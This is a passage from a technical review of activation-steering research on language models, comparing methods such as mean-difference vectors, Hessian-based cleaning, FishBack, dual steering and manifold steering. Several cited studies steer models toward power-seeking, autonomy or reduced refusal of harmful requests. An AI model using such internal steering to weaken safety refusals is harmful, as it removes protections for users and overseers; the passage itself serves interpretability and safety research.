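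Liu's explanation is that nearly all the length of Gemma's activations lies along one dimension. A push that is small relative to the whole activation may then be large relative to the remaining dimensions, which hold most of the useful information. This is plausible, but it rests on one model. Across all eight models, the relationship between this concentration and the collapse threshold was not statistically significant.

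Ranking models by the raw steering strength they tolerate can give a very different order from ranking them by the size of the push relative to their activations. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found that Mistral 7B had the narrowest usable range of the models it tested. All of Mistral's outputs were usable at the strengths tested between −2.5 and 2.5, but none were usable at −6. In Liu's tests, Mistral tolerated the longest pushes relative to its activations. The two studies used different directions, but the difference in units alone could reverse the order.

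### Why some growth in length helps

Some steering methods rotate the activation and then restore its original length, which is intended to do less damage. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether this helps on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

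They then rotated every activation to the same cosine with the concept direction and varied only the length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 1.2 times as long reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the length fixed. Scores for the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition can already lengthen the activation this much, since a perpendicular push that reaches a cosine of 0.7 makes it 1.4 times as long.

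The next layer normalises its input, so lengthening an activation without changing its direction gives that layer no extra information, although Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. Length matters only because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition changes the direction of a longer vector less. Strong steering may cause later layers to produce unsuitable outputs, and extra length would then reduce how much those outputs change the direction.

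The benefit also depends on the steering method. When Aparin and Gaintseva used one fixed strength for all tokens, as in CAA, restoring the original length made little difference. They steered at only one layer per model and didn't test scaling factors above 1.2, so the best amount of growth is still unclear.

### The validity-decay model

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to describe the whole response to steering with one formula. They use pairs of answers, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than anything else, and is meant to measure whether the output is still valid.

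When Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were steered towards psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts, preference at first rose almost linearly with steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was usually highest near a strength of zero and fell in both directions.

Their explanation is that natural activations lie near a surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. They represent this loss of reliability with a validity factor:

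D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Validity is highest at strength α₀, while L and p control how quickly it falls. The exponent p here has nothing to do with the one for plateaus. The formula for preference is

preference = (kα + q)D(α) + b

where k is the effect per unit of strength, q depends on the input and b is an offset. The formula for utility has no kα term, so it changes only through D.

The formula can produce several shapes. With α₀ = q = b = 0, k = 1, L = 9 and p = 1, preference rises from 0.9 at strength 1 to 1.5 at strength 3, then falls to 0.9 at strength 9 and 0.3 at strength 30. With p = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, it rises and levels off, with values of 0.9, 2.1, 2.8 and 3.0 at the same strengths.

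Most of the fitted curves had an R² above 0.95, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of α₀, L and p, so the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve has eight. Formulas with that many constants could fit many smooth curves well. Xu and colleagues also refitted the constants on the test questions instead of predicting those curves in advance. They never measured the distance from the surface, but inferred it from the decline it is supposed to explain.

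Normalisation alone can produce the same formula. Suppose that a linear readout with weights w measures a concept from the normalised activation, and that the steering vector v is perpendicular to the original activation h. The readout is then

(w·h + αw·v) / (‖h‖√(1 + g²))

where g = α‖v‖/‖h‖. This is the preference formula with α₀ = 0, p = 0.5 and L = (‖h‖/‖v‖)². If the readout for utility is unaffected by v, it declines by the factor 1/√(1 + g²), as in the utility formula. No surface of natural activations is involved. Fitted values of p near 0.5, and of L near the squared ratio of the lengths, would favour normalisation as the explanation. A faster decline would point to an additional cause in the later layers.

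Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that raised preference with less loss of utility than most alternatives. The training objective rewards preference and utility directly and does not use distance from the surface, so the method's success does not test their explanation either.

Fitted curves can misdescribe the response. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, OLMo-2-7B, working as an agent with tools, had a response of 0.995 at strength 30 and about zero at 43, after its output had collapsed. The fitted S-shaped curve sloped downwards, with its midpoint at 37, within the collapse instead of on the earlier rise. This type of curve was chosen in advance, but it fit best in only one of five other cases.

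### Three patterns in a larger model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found that the shape of the response to larger pushes differs between traits in the same model. Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B with five vectors, which came from probes for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, deference, persistence and attitude to risk. The model could do each of the 50 test tasks by using tools such as web search or by asking the user for help.

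The next table shows two of the traits. "Actions" is the average number of tool calls per task, not counting questions to the user. "No calls" is the share of tasks in which the model neither used a tool nor asked the user, which Yap treats as a sign of incoherence.

| Strength | Autonomy: actions | Autonomy: no calls | Tool use: actions | Tool use: no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
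| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | Not run | Not run |

As steering strength increases, autonomy and deference each rise and then fall. Yap describes tool use as a phase transition, because the model seems to become less coherent at moderate strengths and then settles into a new behaviour, mostly searching the web. Steering persistence or attitude to risk only suppresses behaviour, so the model asks the user less often but does not act more instead.

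The evidence for a phase transition is limited. The number of actions rose at every step, and only the share of tasks without calls got worse before it improved. Its rise from 38% to 58% is a difference of 10 tasks out of 50, which is barely significant even before correcting for the many conditions Yap tested. The later fall to 26% is much clearer. This share is also a rough measure of incoherence, since the unsteered model made no calls in 38% of tasks.

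If the recovery is real, it is hard to reconcile with the validity-decay model, in which utility keeps falling once a push passes the point of highest validity. The inverted U fits that model better, but Yap's data include no strengths between 3 and 5, so they cannot show whether autonomy declined gradually or dropped suddenly.

The size of the push does not explain the differences between traits. At strength 3, the deference vector stopped all tool calls, while the model still made calls in 74% of tasks under the tool-use vector, even though the tool-use push was larger. Yap gives the two pushes as 10.2 and 12.8 times the "RMS" of the activation. If this means the root mean square of the activation's 2,048 numbers, the pushes were about 23% and 28% of the activation's length. Both are far below the 1.4 to 1.8 times the activation's length at which most of Liu's models collapsed, so a collapse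 threshold measured with random neurons may greatly overestimate how large a push a model can tolerate along a behavioural direction.

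## Are some directions too sharply curved to steer along?

Steering can push a model further in some directions than in others before the model behaves badly. Azizi and colleagues argue that steering vectors contain a small component along directions to which the model is extremely sensitive, and that this component causes much of the bad behaviour. They use the curvature of the model's response to find these directions, then subtract the component from the vector.

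### The steering Hessian

The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal (as in "I can't help with that"). The steering Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over a set of prompts with respect to the steering vector v.

Write ℓ for the loss on one prompt, z for the logits, p for the next-token probabilities, and J for the matrix of the logits' slopes with respect to the activation. The Hessian is then

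H = α² × average of [Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ)∇²zⱼ]

where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression with J on both sides is the Gauss–Newton term. It is the part of the curvature that comes from converting logits into a loss, and it is large along directions that change the logits quickly. The sum over tokens j contains the curvature of the logits themselves, which comes from the nonlinearity of the later layers.

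When only two answers are possible, the Gauss–Newton curvature along a direction is p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of one answer and s is the slope of the logit difference. At p = 0.5, a direction with a slope of 3 has a curvature of 2.25, and one with a slope of 0.1 has a curvature of 0.0025. The first curvature is 900 times the second, although the logit difference changes linearly along both directions.

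Azizi and colleagues say that the Gauss–Newton term typically dominates, but they do not report the sizes of the two terms. If they are right, a direction is sharply curved mainly because the output is very sensitive to movement along it.

### Removing the sharp component

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Azizi and colleagues call the 15 with the largest absolute curvature sharp and the 15 with the smallest flat. In their experiments, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. To clean a steering vector, they subtract its component along each sharp direction:

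v_cleaned = v − Σ (eᵢ·v)eᵢ

where the sum runs over the 15 sharp directions eᵢ. The subtracted part held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, which is 10% to 22% of its length. The cleaned vector is less than 3% shorter than the original and has a cosine of more than 0.97 with it.

The experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four tasks: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful answers to provocative prompts, and refusal of harmful requests. With three layers for each model and task, there are 36 conditions. Each condition used 20 pairs of examples to compute the mean difference, 12 prompts to estimate the Hessian, and 100 other prompts for testing.

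In the first experiment, the steering vector was the sharp component alone, rescaled. An input counted as reversed if the target token was then less likely than a token for the opposite behaviour. Averaged over ten steering strengths, the reversal rate was between 53% and 100% in every condition.

They then compared the original and cleaned vectors on free text, in 25 conditions covering every task except respectful answers. The cleaned vector did better in all 25. The gains were largest for refusal, where the mean difference had made two of the models refuse less often:

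| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

On sentiment, cleaning raised the score at one Mistral layer from 0.67 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1. Honesty improved much less, by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 answers per condition. At layer 14 of Llama, the best honesty score after cleaning was 0.765, which only matched the unsteered model's score. Removing five directions produced that score, while removing 25 produced a lower score than the original vector. For honesty, cleaning therefore mostly limited the harm that steering caused.

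### Do sharp directions reverse behaviour?

The reversal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because reversals are defined without comparison to the unsteered model. If a model already prefers the opposite token on 70% of inputs, a vector with no effect has a reversal rate of 70%. Random directions produced rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp directions are no higher than 86%. The other 17 are more convincing, especially the 100% rates for refusal on Llama.

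Flat directions had lower reversal rates than random ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. But even at the best layer for each combination, their rates ranged from 0% to 71%. The flat directions are also less well determined than the sharp ones, because the numerical method kept finding smaller curvatures the longer it ran.

A rate of 100% also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Azizi and colleagues argue that sharp directions cause reversals because J varies erratically between inputs, but erratic variation should produce a mixture of right and wrong effects. A vector that moved every input the wrong way would be quite consistent, and changing its sign might make it useful.

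We cannot use the Hessian to distinguish these cases, because its Gauss–Newton term squares the slopes before averaging them. For example, if one direction has a slope of 2 on both of two inputs and another has slopes of 2 and −2, both have an average squared slope of 4. But only steering along the first direction changes the output the same way on both inputs.

### Reversed mean differences

Azizi and colleagues found that the mean difference had the wrong sign for honesty on all three models, for respectful answers on Llama, and for refusal on Qwen and Llama. They suggest that it reflects surface features, such as wording or answer format, that happen to go with the opposite behaviour. They did not test this directly.

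The reversal also depends on the set-up. In another comparison in the same paper, steering with uncorrected mean differences for refusal produced refusal rates of 92% on Qwen and 86% on Llama, well above the unsteered rates in the table.

Changing the sign of a reversed vector did not repair it. At layer 10 of Qwen, the mean difference lowered refusal from 78% to 44%, and its negative also lowered it, to 68%. The cleaned vector raised it to 98%. At layer 14 of Llama, the mean difference lowered refusal from 62% to 24%, and its negative lowered it to 38%. The cleaned vector beat the negative of the mean difference in all four reversed refusal conditions and in eight of ten honesty conditions.

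Curvature could explain why adding and subtracting the vector both lower refusal, since a quadratic term has the same effect in either direction. But linear responses could also explain this if their slopes differed between prompts. Suppose a model refuses every prompt, and the vector raises the refusal logit on half of them and lowers it on the rest. A strong push in either direction would then end refusal on half of the prompts. Measuring each prompt's response at several steering strengths would show which explanation is correct.

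### Is curvature the reason that cleaning helps?

Cleaning changes the vector's direction as well as its curvature. Sharp directions have the largest effects on the logits, so cleaning also removes some of the vector's strongest first-order effects. The free-text results are good evidence that the sharp component of a mean difference does harm, but they do not show that curvature causes the harm.

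Azizi and colleagues say that cleaning reduces directional curvature by up to 12 times, with a median of four. These figures are ratios of the Hessian's largest curvature to its sixteenth largest. They would describe the change in the steering vector's curvature only if the original vector pointed exactly along the sharpest direction, but at most 5% of its squared length lies along the 15 sharpest directions combined. If the largest curvature is 4 and the sixteenth is 1, these 15 directions contribute at most 0.2 to the curvature of the whole vector. The paper does not give the curvature of the rest of the vector, so we can't tell what fraction of the total this is.

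A similar problem affects the claim that the sharp component, with 2.6% of the steering vector's squared length, accounts for essentially all of the change that steering caused in Llama's next-token probabilities. Steering with the sharp component alone produced about the same KL divergence as steering with the full vector, but the component had been rescaled to the full vector's length, which made it about six times as long as it is inside that vector. Removing the component from the full vector is a better test, and doing so cut the divergence by a factor of three to four.

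One control rules out the simpler explanation that sharp directions are just those along which activations naturally vary most. In one Qwen condition, the 15 sharp directions and the 15 highest-variance directions had an average cosine of 0.077, close to the roughly 0.05 expected for two random sets of 15. Removing the high-variance directions left the target token 2.1 percentage points less likely than its opposite, while removing the sharp ones left it 0.6 points more likely.

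The sharp directions also depend on the loss and on the prompts. The Gauss–Newton term does not contain the target token, so swapping one target token for another should change the sharp directions only through the curvature of the logits. Azizi and colleagues tested a different change on one Llama condition, replacing the single token with six to eight tokens for each side. The two sets of sharp directions had a cosine of 0.61, so they overlapped substantially but not completely, and the cleaned vectors performed about equally well (0.83 and 0.85 for honesty). They acknowledge that it is unknown whether directions found from 12 prompts still work on very different prompts. They also computed the Hessian at a strength of 1 but tested free text at strengths of 3 and 5, where higher-order terms may matter more.

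### Sensitive directions that steer well

Other researchers look for sensitive directions to steer along. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use the Jacobian between two layers, the matrix of derivatives of a later activation with respect to an earlier one. Its leading singular vectors are the directions in which a small push at the earlier layer changes the later activation most. The method needs no examples of the target behaviour and finds several directions with about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

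A forum post on the method, *Power Steering*, describes a vector that raised a small base model's accuracy on simple arithmetic problems from 6% to 90%. The vector made the model work through the steps instead of copying the pattern of the previous answers. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. On questions about accepting correction, the Jacobian vectors shifted a 14-billion-parameter model's choices more than CAA did, but at high strengths they more often left the model without a clear answer.

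These results are consistent with the finding that the sharp component of a mean difference is harmful. The arithmetic vector was the best from a search over 378 pairs of layers, and the vector for accepting correction was chosen from 12 candidates for its large, nearly proportional effect. The sharp component, by contrast, is a fixed mixture of 15 directions, with weights and signs taken from the mean difference. Whether a sensitive direction helps or harms can depend on its sign.

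The two methods also measure different kinds of sensitivity. A push can greatly change a later activation without changing the next token. Its direction is then prominent in the layer-to-layer Jacobian but flat in the steering Hessian. However, the results do conflict with the broader claim that sensitive directions are only noise. A direct test would be to steer along each sharp direction separately, using both signs.

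Averaging slopes with their signs intact avoids the ambiguity of squared slopes. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) explains that the Jacobian lens does this. The lens averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the final one over many prompts, then uses the average to assign each word in the vocabulary a direction that should make the model more likely to produce that word.

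*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested these directions on 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, steering at about half depth made the intended word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words tested. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, steering succeeded for 52% of words at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. First-order predictions of the effect on all other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects. Producing a particular word is easier than changing a trait such as honesty, but the result shows that a strong, sensitive direction can behave predictably.

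*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the embeddings of a new prompt by a Jacobian recorded on the phrase "The Golden Gate" and adds the result to the activation. The evidence consists of sample texts in which the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge even where it hardly fits.

### Measuring a push by its effect on the output

Instead of deleting sensitive directions, a researcher can charge for using them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure the size of a push δ by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities. For a small push, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about

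½ δᵀGδ, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The matrix G is the pulled-back Fisher metric. Apart from the factor α², it is the same matrix as the Gauss–Newton term for a single input, so pushing along a sharp direction of that term changes the output a lot.

Let q be the gradient of a probe's score for the target concept. FishBack looks for the push that raises this score by a chosen amount ρ with the smallest change in the output. If G is invertible, the solution is

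δ = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first axis is sharp. The table gives the KL divergence, ½δᵀGδ, when each method raises the concept score by 1:

| Gradient of the concept score | Push along the gradient | Push with the sharp axis removed | FishBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0.1) | 4.42 | 50 | 4.13 |

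Removing the sharp axis works almost as well as the optimum when the concept depends equally on both axes. But if the concept depends mostly on the sharp axis, removing it forces a much longer push along the other axis, which disturbs the output far more. This may be why removing too many directions from the honesty vector made it worse.

FishBack also recomputes the gradient for each input, which guarantees that a small push raises the probe's score on every input. A fixed vector may not, so recomputing the gradient addresses anti-steering more directly than reducing curvature does. If the probe is poor, however, a higher score may not mean more of the wanted behaviour.

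### Results on word forms

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three grammatical changes: "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". They chose contexts in which the three most likely next words were all verb forms of the relevant kind, with a combined probability of at least 70%. Each method raised the probability of the target form, relative to the base form, to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each level, they compared the methods' side effects, measured as the KL divergence over all words outside the verb pairs.

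The table shows each alternative's median side effect divided by FishBack's, at early and middle layers for the two larger models and at all four tested layers for GPT-2. Values above 1 mean FishBack had the smaller side effect.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the existing methods for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

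Comparing the versions with and without G is the most informative test. Both recompute the gradient for each input, so the comparison shows that G itself reduces side effects. However, the mean difference had smaller side effects than FishBack in about three cases out of ten.

At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity being spread more evenly across directions at those layers, which leaves less to correct. The table includes only cases where both methods reached all four target probabilities. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of the targets, depending on the layer, and the mean difference reached 52% to 55%.

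FishBack takes much more compute than adding a fixed vector. On the larger models, each case needs the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes to estimate G, and about two more for each of 30 steps. The tests cover only the next word in contexts where the verb form is already in question, so they do not show whether the method would help with honesty or refusal in longer answers.

G is a local measure, so it can also miss the effect of a large push. On a plateau, G is close to zero even if a larger push would cause a sudden change.

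Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Prompt Geometry* that the Fisher metric can work for larger changes if it is recomputed along the path. They replaced single words in messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and compared several measures of the size of each edit with the change in the next-token probabilities. On a small Qwen model, the rank correlation with that change was 0.21 for ordinary distance between the word embeddings and 0.84 for the Fisher metric added up along a straight path between them. They tested only two small models and changed the input embeddings, not activations at a middle layer.

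### Dual steering

At the final layer, where no later layers remain between the activation and the logits, FishBack reduces to an earlier method called dual steering. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that two sets of coordinates can describe a model's next-token probabilities. One is the final activation, and the other, called the dual coordinates, is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Ordinary steering adds a probe's weights to the activation, while dual steering adds them to the dual coordinates.

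In practice, the method takes many small steps Δ, each of which solves

CΔ = εβ

where β is the probe, ε sets the step size and C is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the current probabilities. When nearly all the probability is on a few tokens, C is almost singular and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to its diagonal.

Among all final activations with the same probe score, dual steering provably reaches the one whose next-token probabilities are closest to the original in KL divergence. For example, if "father" and "friend" are likely next words after the prompt "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Dual steering comes as close as possible to this ideal if we also assume that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept at every activation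 steering might reach, and that the concept is independent of the rest of the meaning. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real model.

Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B to change verb forms and switch from English to French, and ran similar tests on a model that matches images with captions. Dual steering generally preserved unrelated probabilities better than ordinary steering at the same level of success. In one example, ordinary steering from "maintain" to "maintains" temporarily shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to". But ordinary steering with a mean difference sometimes did about as well by KL divergence, particularly when the relevant word pairs already held nearly all the probability.

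These tests changed only the final layer, whereas steering usually acts much earlier. Wang and colleagues also used the final-layer metric at earlier layers without the Jacobian. This method reached only 22% to 37% of the target probabilities on Llama-3-8B and 13% to 20% on Qwen3-8B. Where it succeeded on Qwen, its median side effects were 1.4 to 3.6 times FishBack's.

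## Do concepts lie along curves that a straight push leaves?

The Hessian and the Fisher metric describe how outputs change around an activation, while activation geometry describes where natural activations lie. If a concept lies along a curve, a straight push moves an activation off the curve to points the model rarely or never produces and may process badly.

### Circles and helices

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line between two points separated by an angle θ is cos(θ/2) from the centre, which is zero for opposite points. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, where natural activations may not occur. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the line's length, compared with 67% of the arc from Monday to Thursday.

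CAA adds the same vector to every input, which causes further problems when the concept lies on a circle. On the circle of days of the week, the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Thursday 18 degrees backwards, towards Wednesday. The seven vectors from each day to the next average to zero, because together they lead back to the starting day. Activation geometry alone can therefore cause anti-steering, where an input moves opposite to the intended direction, or produce a mean difference that has no effect.

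A shorter radius can matter even though Aparin and Gaintseva found that direction carries most of the information about the concepts they studied, and the next layer normalises the activation. The circle occupies only a few of the activation's dimensions, so normalising the whole activation does not fully restore the radius. Suppose the part in the circle's plane has length 3 and the rest has length 4. Shrinking the first part to 0.71 of its length reduces its share of the normalised vector from 0.60 to 0.47. At the circle's centre, its share is zero both before and after normalisation.

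A value can also be perfectly readable by a linear probe and still need a different push at each point. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, illustrates this with a helix:

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

Suppose a model represents a concept's value t as the activation (t, cos t, sin t). A probe that reads the first number recovers t exactly, but the push needed to raise t by π/2 depends on the starting point. It is (π/2, −1, 1) from t = 0 and (π/2, −1, −1) from t = π/2. Pushing only along the probe's direction gives the intended probe reading but leaves the other two numbers unchanged. From t = 0, a push of π in that direction ends at (π, 1, 0), while the natural activation for t = π is (π, −1, 0).

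If the later layers use only the first number, this error doesn't matter and the fixed push works perfectly. Finding a curve in the activations is therefore not enough to show that straight steering will fail.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers text-to-image models, gives a general formula for following a curve. An encoder e estimates the position of an activation x along a learned curve γ, and the push is

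γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the push is αw for every activation, which is ordinary steering.

The robot study found such a curve in MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm. As the wrist turns through its full range, one layer's activations trace an open arc. The ends of the arc are far apart, although the wrist positions they represent differ by only 14 degrees. The direction that advances the rotation changes along the arc, so the researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle. They made the rotation on the circle, then converted the result back into a change in activation.

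Moving the activations along the curve turned the wrist the wrong way. For each degree of rotation written into the activations, the wrist turned about a third of a degree in the opposite direction, or 1.0 to 1.3 degrees when the researchers repeated the edit at every step. They explain that these activations record where the wrist is, so the model corrects for a rotation that has not happened. Other variables had simpler shapes. The arm's position occupied a nearly flat three-dimensional space, and pushing along a single direction opened or closed the gripper, although it also disturbed the arm.

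### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve gives more natural outputs. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and questions about days ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters and ages. They worked at the last token in layer 28 of 32, late enough for the model to have represented the answer.

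To fit the curve, they kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and averaged the activations for all prompts with the same answer. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through these averages, closing it for days and months and leaving it open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the model's average output probabilities for each answer, taking square roots first so that ordinary distances would measure differences between probability distributions.

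They compared three kinds of path from one answer's average activation to another's:

- Linear steering follows the straight line between the two averages.
- Manifold steering follows the fitted activation curve.
- Pullback steering begins with a path along the output curve and searches for activations that produce those outputs.

For the first two, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. CAA adds a vector to each prompt's own activation, so these experiments do not test CAA directly.

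Probability moved in order from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural an output p was by its distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), from the nearest distribution q on the output curve, and added up the distances at all 50 points. The table also gives the average distance as an overlap, Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 100% for identical distributions.

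| Task | Curve: total distance | Line: total distance | Curve: overlap | Line: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99% | 98% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

The total for the straight line was 2.6 to 3.0 times the total for the curve. For days and months, however, even the straight line gave outputs close to natural ones on average. The comparison concerns the outputs between the endpoints, so someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" can use the endpoint and ignore the path.

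Two features of the experiment favour the curve. First, the curve passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we should expect these days to appear in order. Steering along straight segments through the same averages would test whether the smooth curve adds anything. Second, manifold steering replaced only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the unnatural outputs may therefore come from discarding the rest of the prompt's activation rather than from leaving the curve.

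Pullback steering is better evidence, because its search uses no average activations from between the endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a straight path and adjusted it until its outputs matched 20 target distributions as closely as possible. The path moved towards the activation curve, fitting it with an R² of 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. However, this R² ignores any movement outside the directions in which the curve extends.

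They also found that distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.89 to 0.999, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with the output distances at only 0.36 to 0.89. The highest correlations, for letters and ages, are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so both distances grow with the number of steps between two answers. This would happen even if the average activations were scattered at random, as long as the steps were similar in size.

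In an experiment beyond these question sets, Llama read a long random walk over words that the researchers had assigned to a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along a fitted surface moved the predicted position up or down without moving it sideways, while straight steering made it jump between the endpoints. In another experiment, a small network predicted video frames of a car on a hill. The straight path produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars, and the curved path produced smooth movement. The frames are useful evidence, but the numerical agreement between activations and outputs is partly built in, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position.

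### Comparing paths with the same replacement

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the same 64 dimensions for the straight line and the spline, which removed one difference between the methods. They also tested a learned path. To find it, they trained an encoder to make distances between activations match differences in output, then searched for the shortest path by that measure. The learned path needs no labelled averages or known order, but it replaces all 4,096 dimensions.

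The distances below are on a different scale from those in the previous table. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Line: distance | Spline: distance | Learned path: distance | Line and spline: target | Learned path: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
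| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

With the same replacement, the spline had almost no advantage, but neither path steered well. On the days task, the most likely next token was a day of the week at only about 4% to 5% of the points. Two methods that barely change the answer will give similar results whatever the shape of the activations, so this result does not refute manifold steering. But it leaves unexplained why the spline controlled the output in one study and not in the other.

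The learned path reached the target more strongly, but its outputs were more natural only on days and months. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the whole activation accounts for part of its strength. For days, they also calculated the exact output-based measure, which is closely related to the Fisher metric. The path they found with it differed from the learned one by only 0.2% of the distance between endpoints. The encoder may have learned the measure very accurately, or both searches may have stayed close to the same starting path. Testing a straight line that also replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation would help distinguish these possibilities and show how much of the advantage comes from the path's shape.

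### A circular representation without circular arithmetic

A model can represent a concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding six and eight to get 14, rather than by rotating six steps around the circle. It uses the same base-10 addition as in other tasks, then converts 14 to February.

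This is compatible with manifold steering, which changes the representation of the answer after most of the calculation is done. Changing the sum itself would require steering the features the model uses for addition, whose periods are 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only outputs, not the intermediate steps of a calculation.

### Curveball steering

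Refusal and power-seeking have no obvious circle or sequence to fit. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, therefore use a method that needs only two groups of examples, with and without the behaviour. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight directions in which activations vary most. Kernel PCA does the same in a larger space whose coordinates include products of the original numbers. The researchers define this space through the kernel

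k(x, y) = (x·y + b)ᵖ

where b is a constant and p is 2 or 3. A straight line in the larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

To steer an activation, the method projects it into the kernel space, adds the mean difference calculated there, and converts the result back. The conversion has no exact formula, so the method approximates it. It also saves the part of the original activation that the projection loses and adds it back at the end. With p = 1, the method reduces to linear steering in an ordinary PCA space.

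Raval and colleagues measured curvature as the shortest distance between two points along a learned surface divided by the straight-line distance between them. On a circle, this ratio is 1.11 for points 90 degrees apart and 1.57 for opposite points. They estimated the ratio with variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations and reconstruct them, using 500 random pairs of points for each of four behaviours. The ratios were often well above 1 and differed between behaviours.

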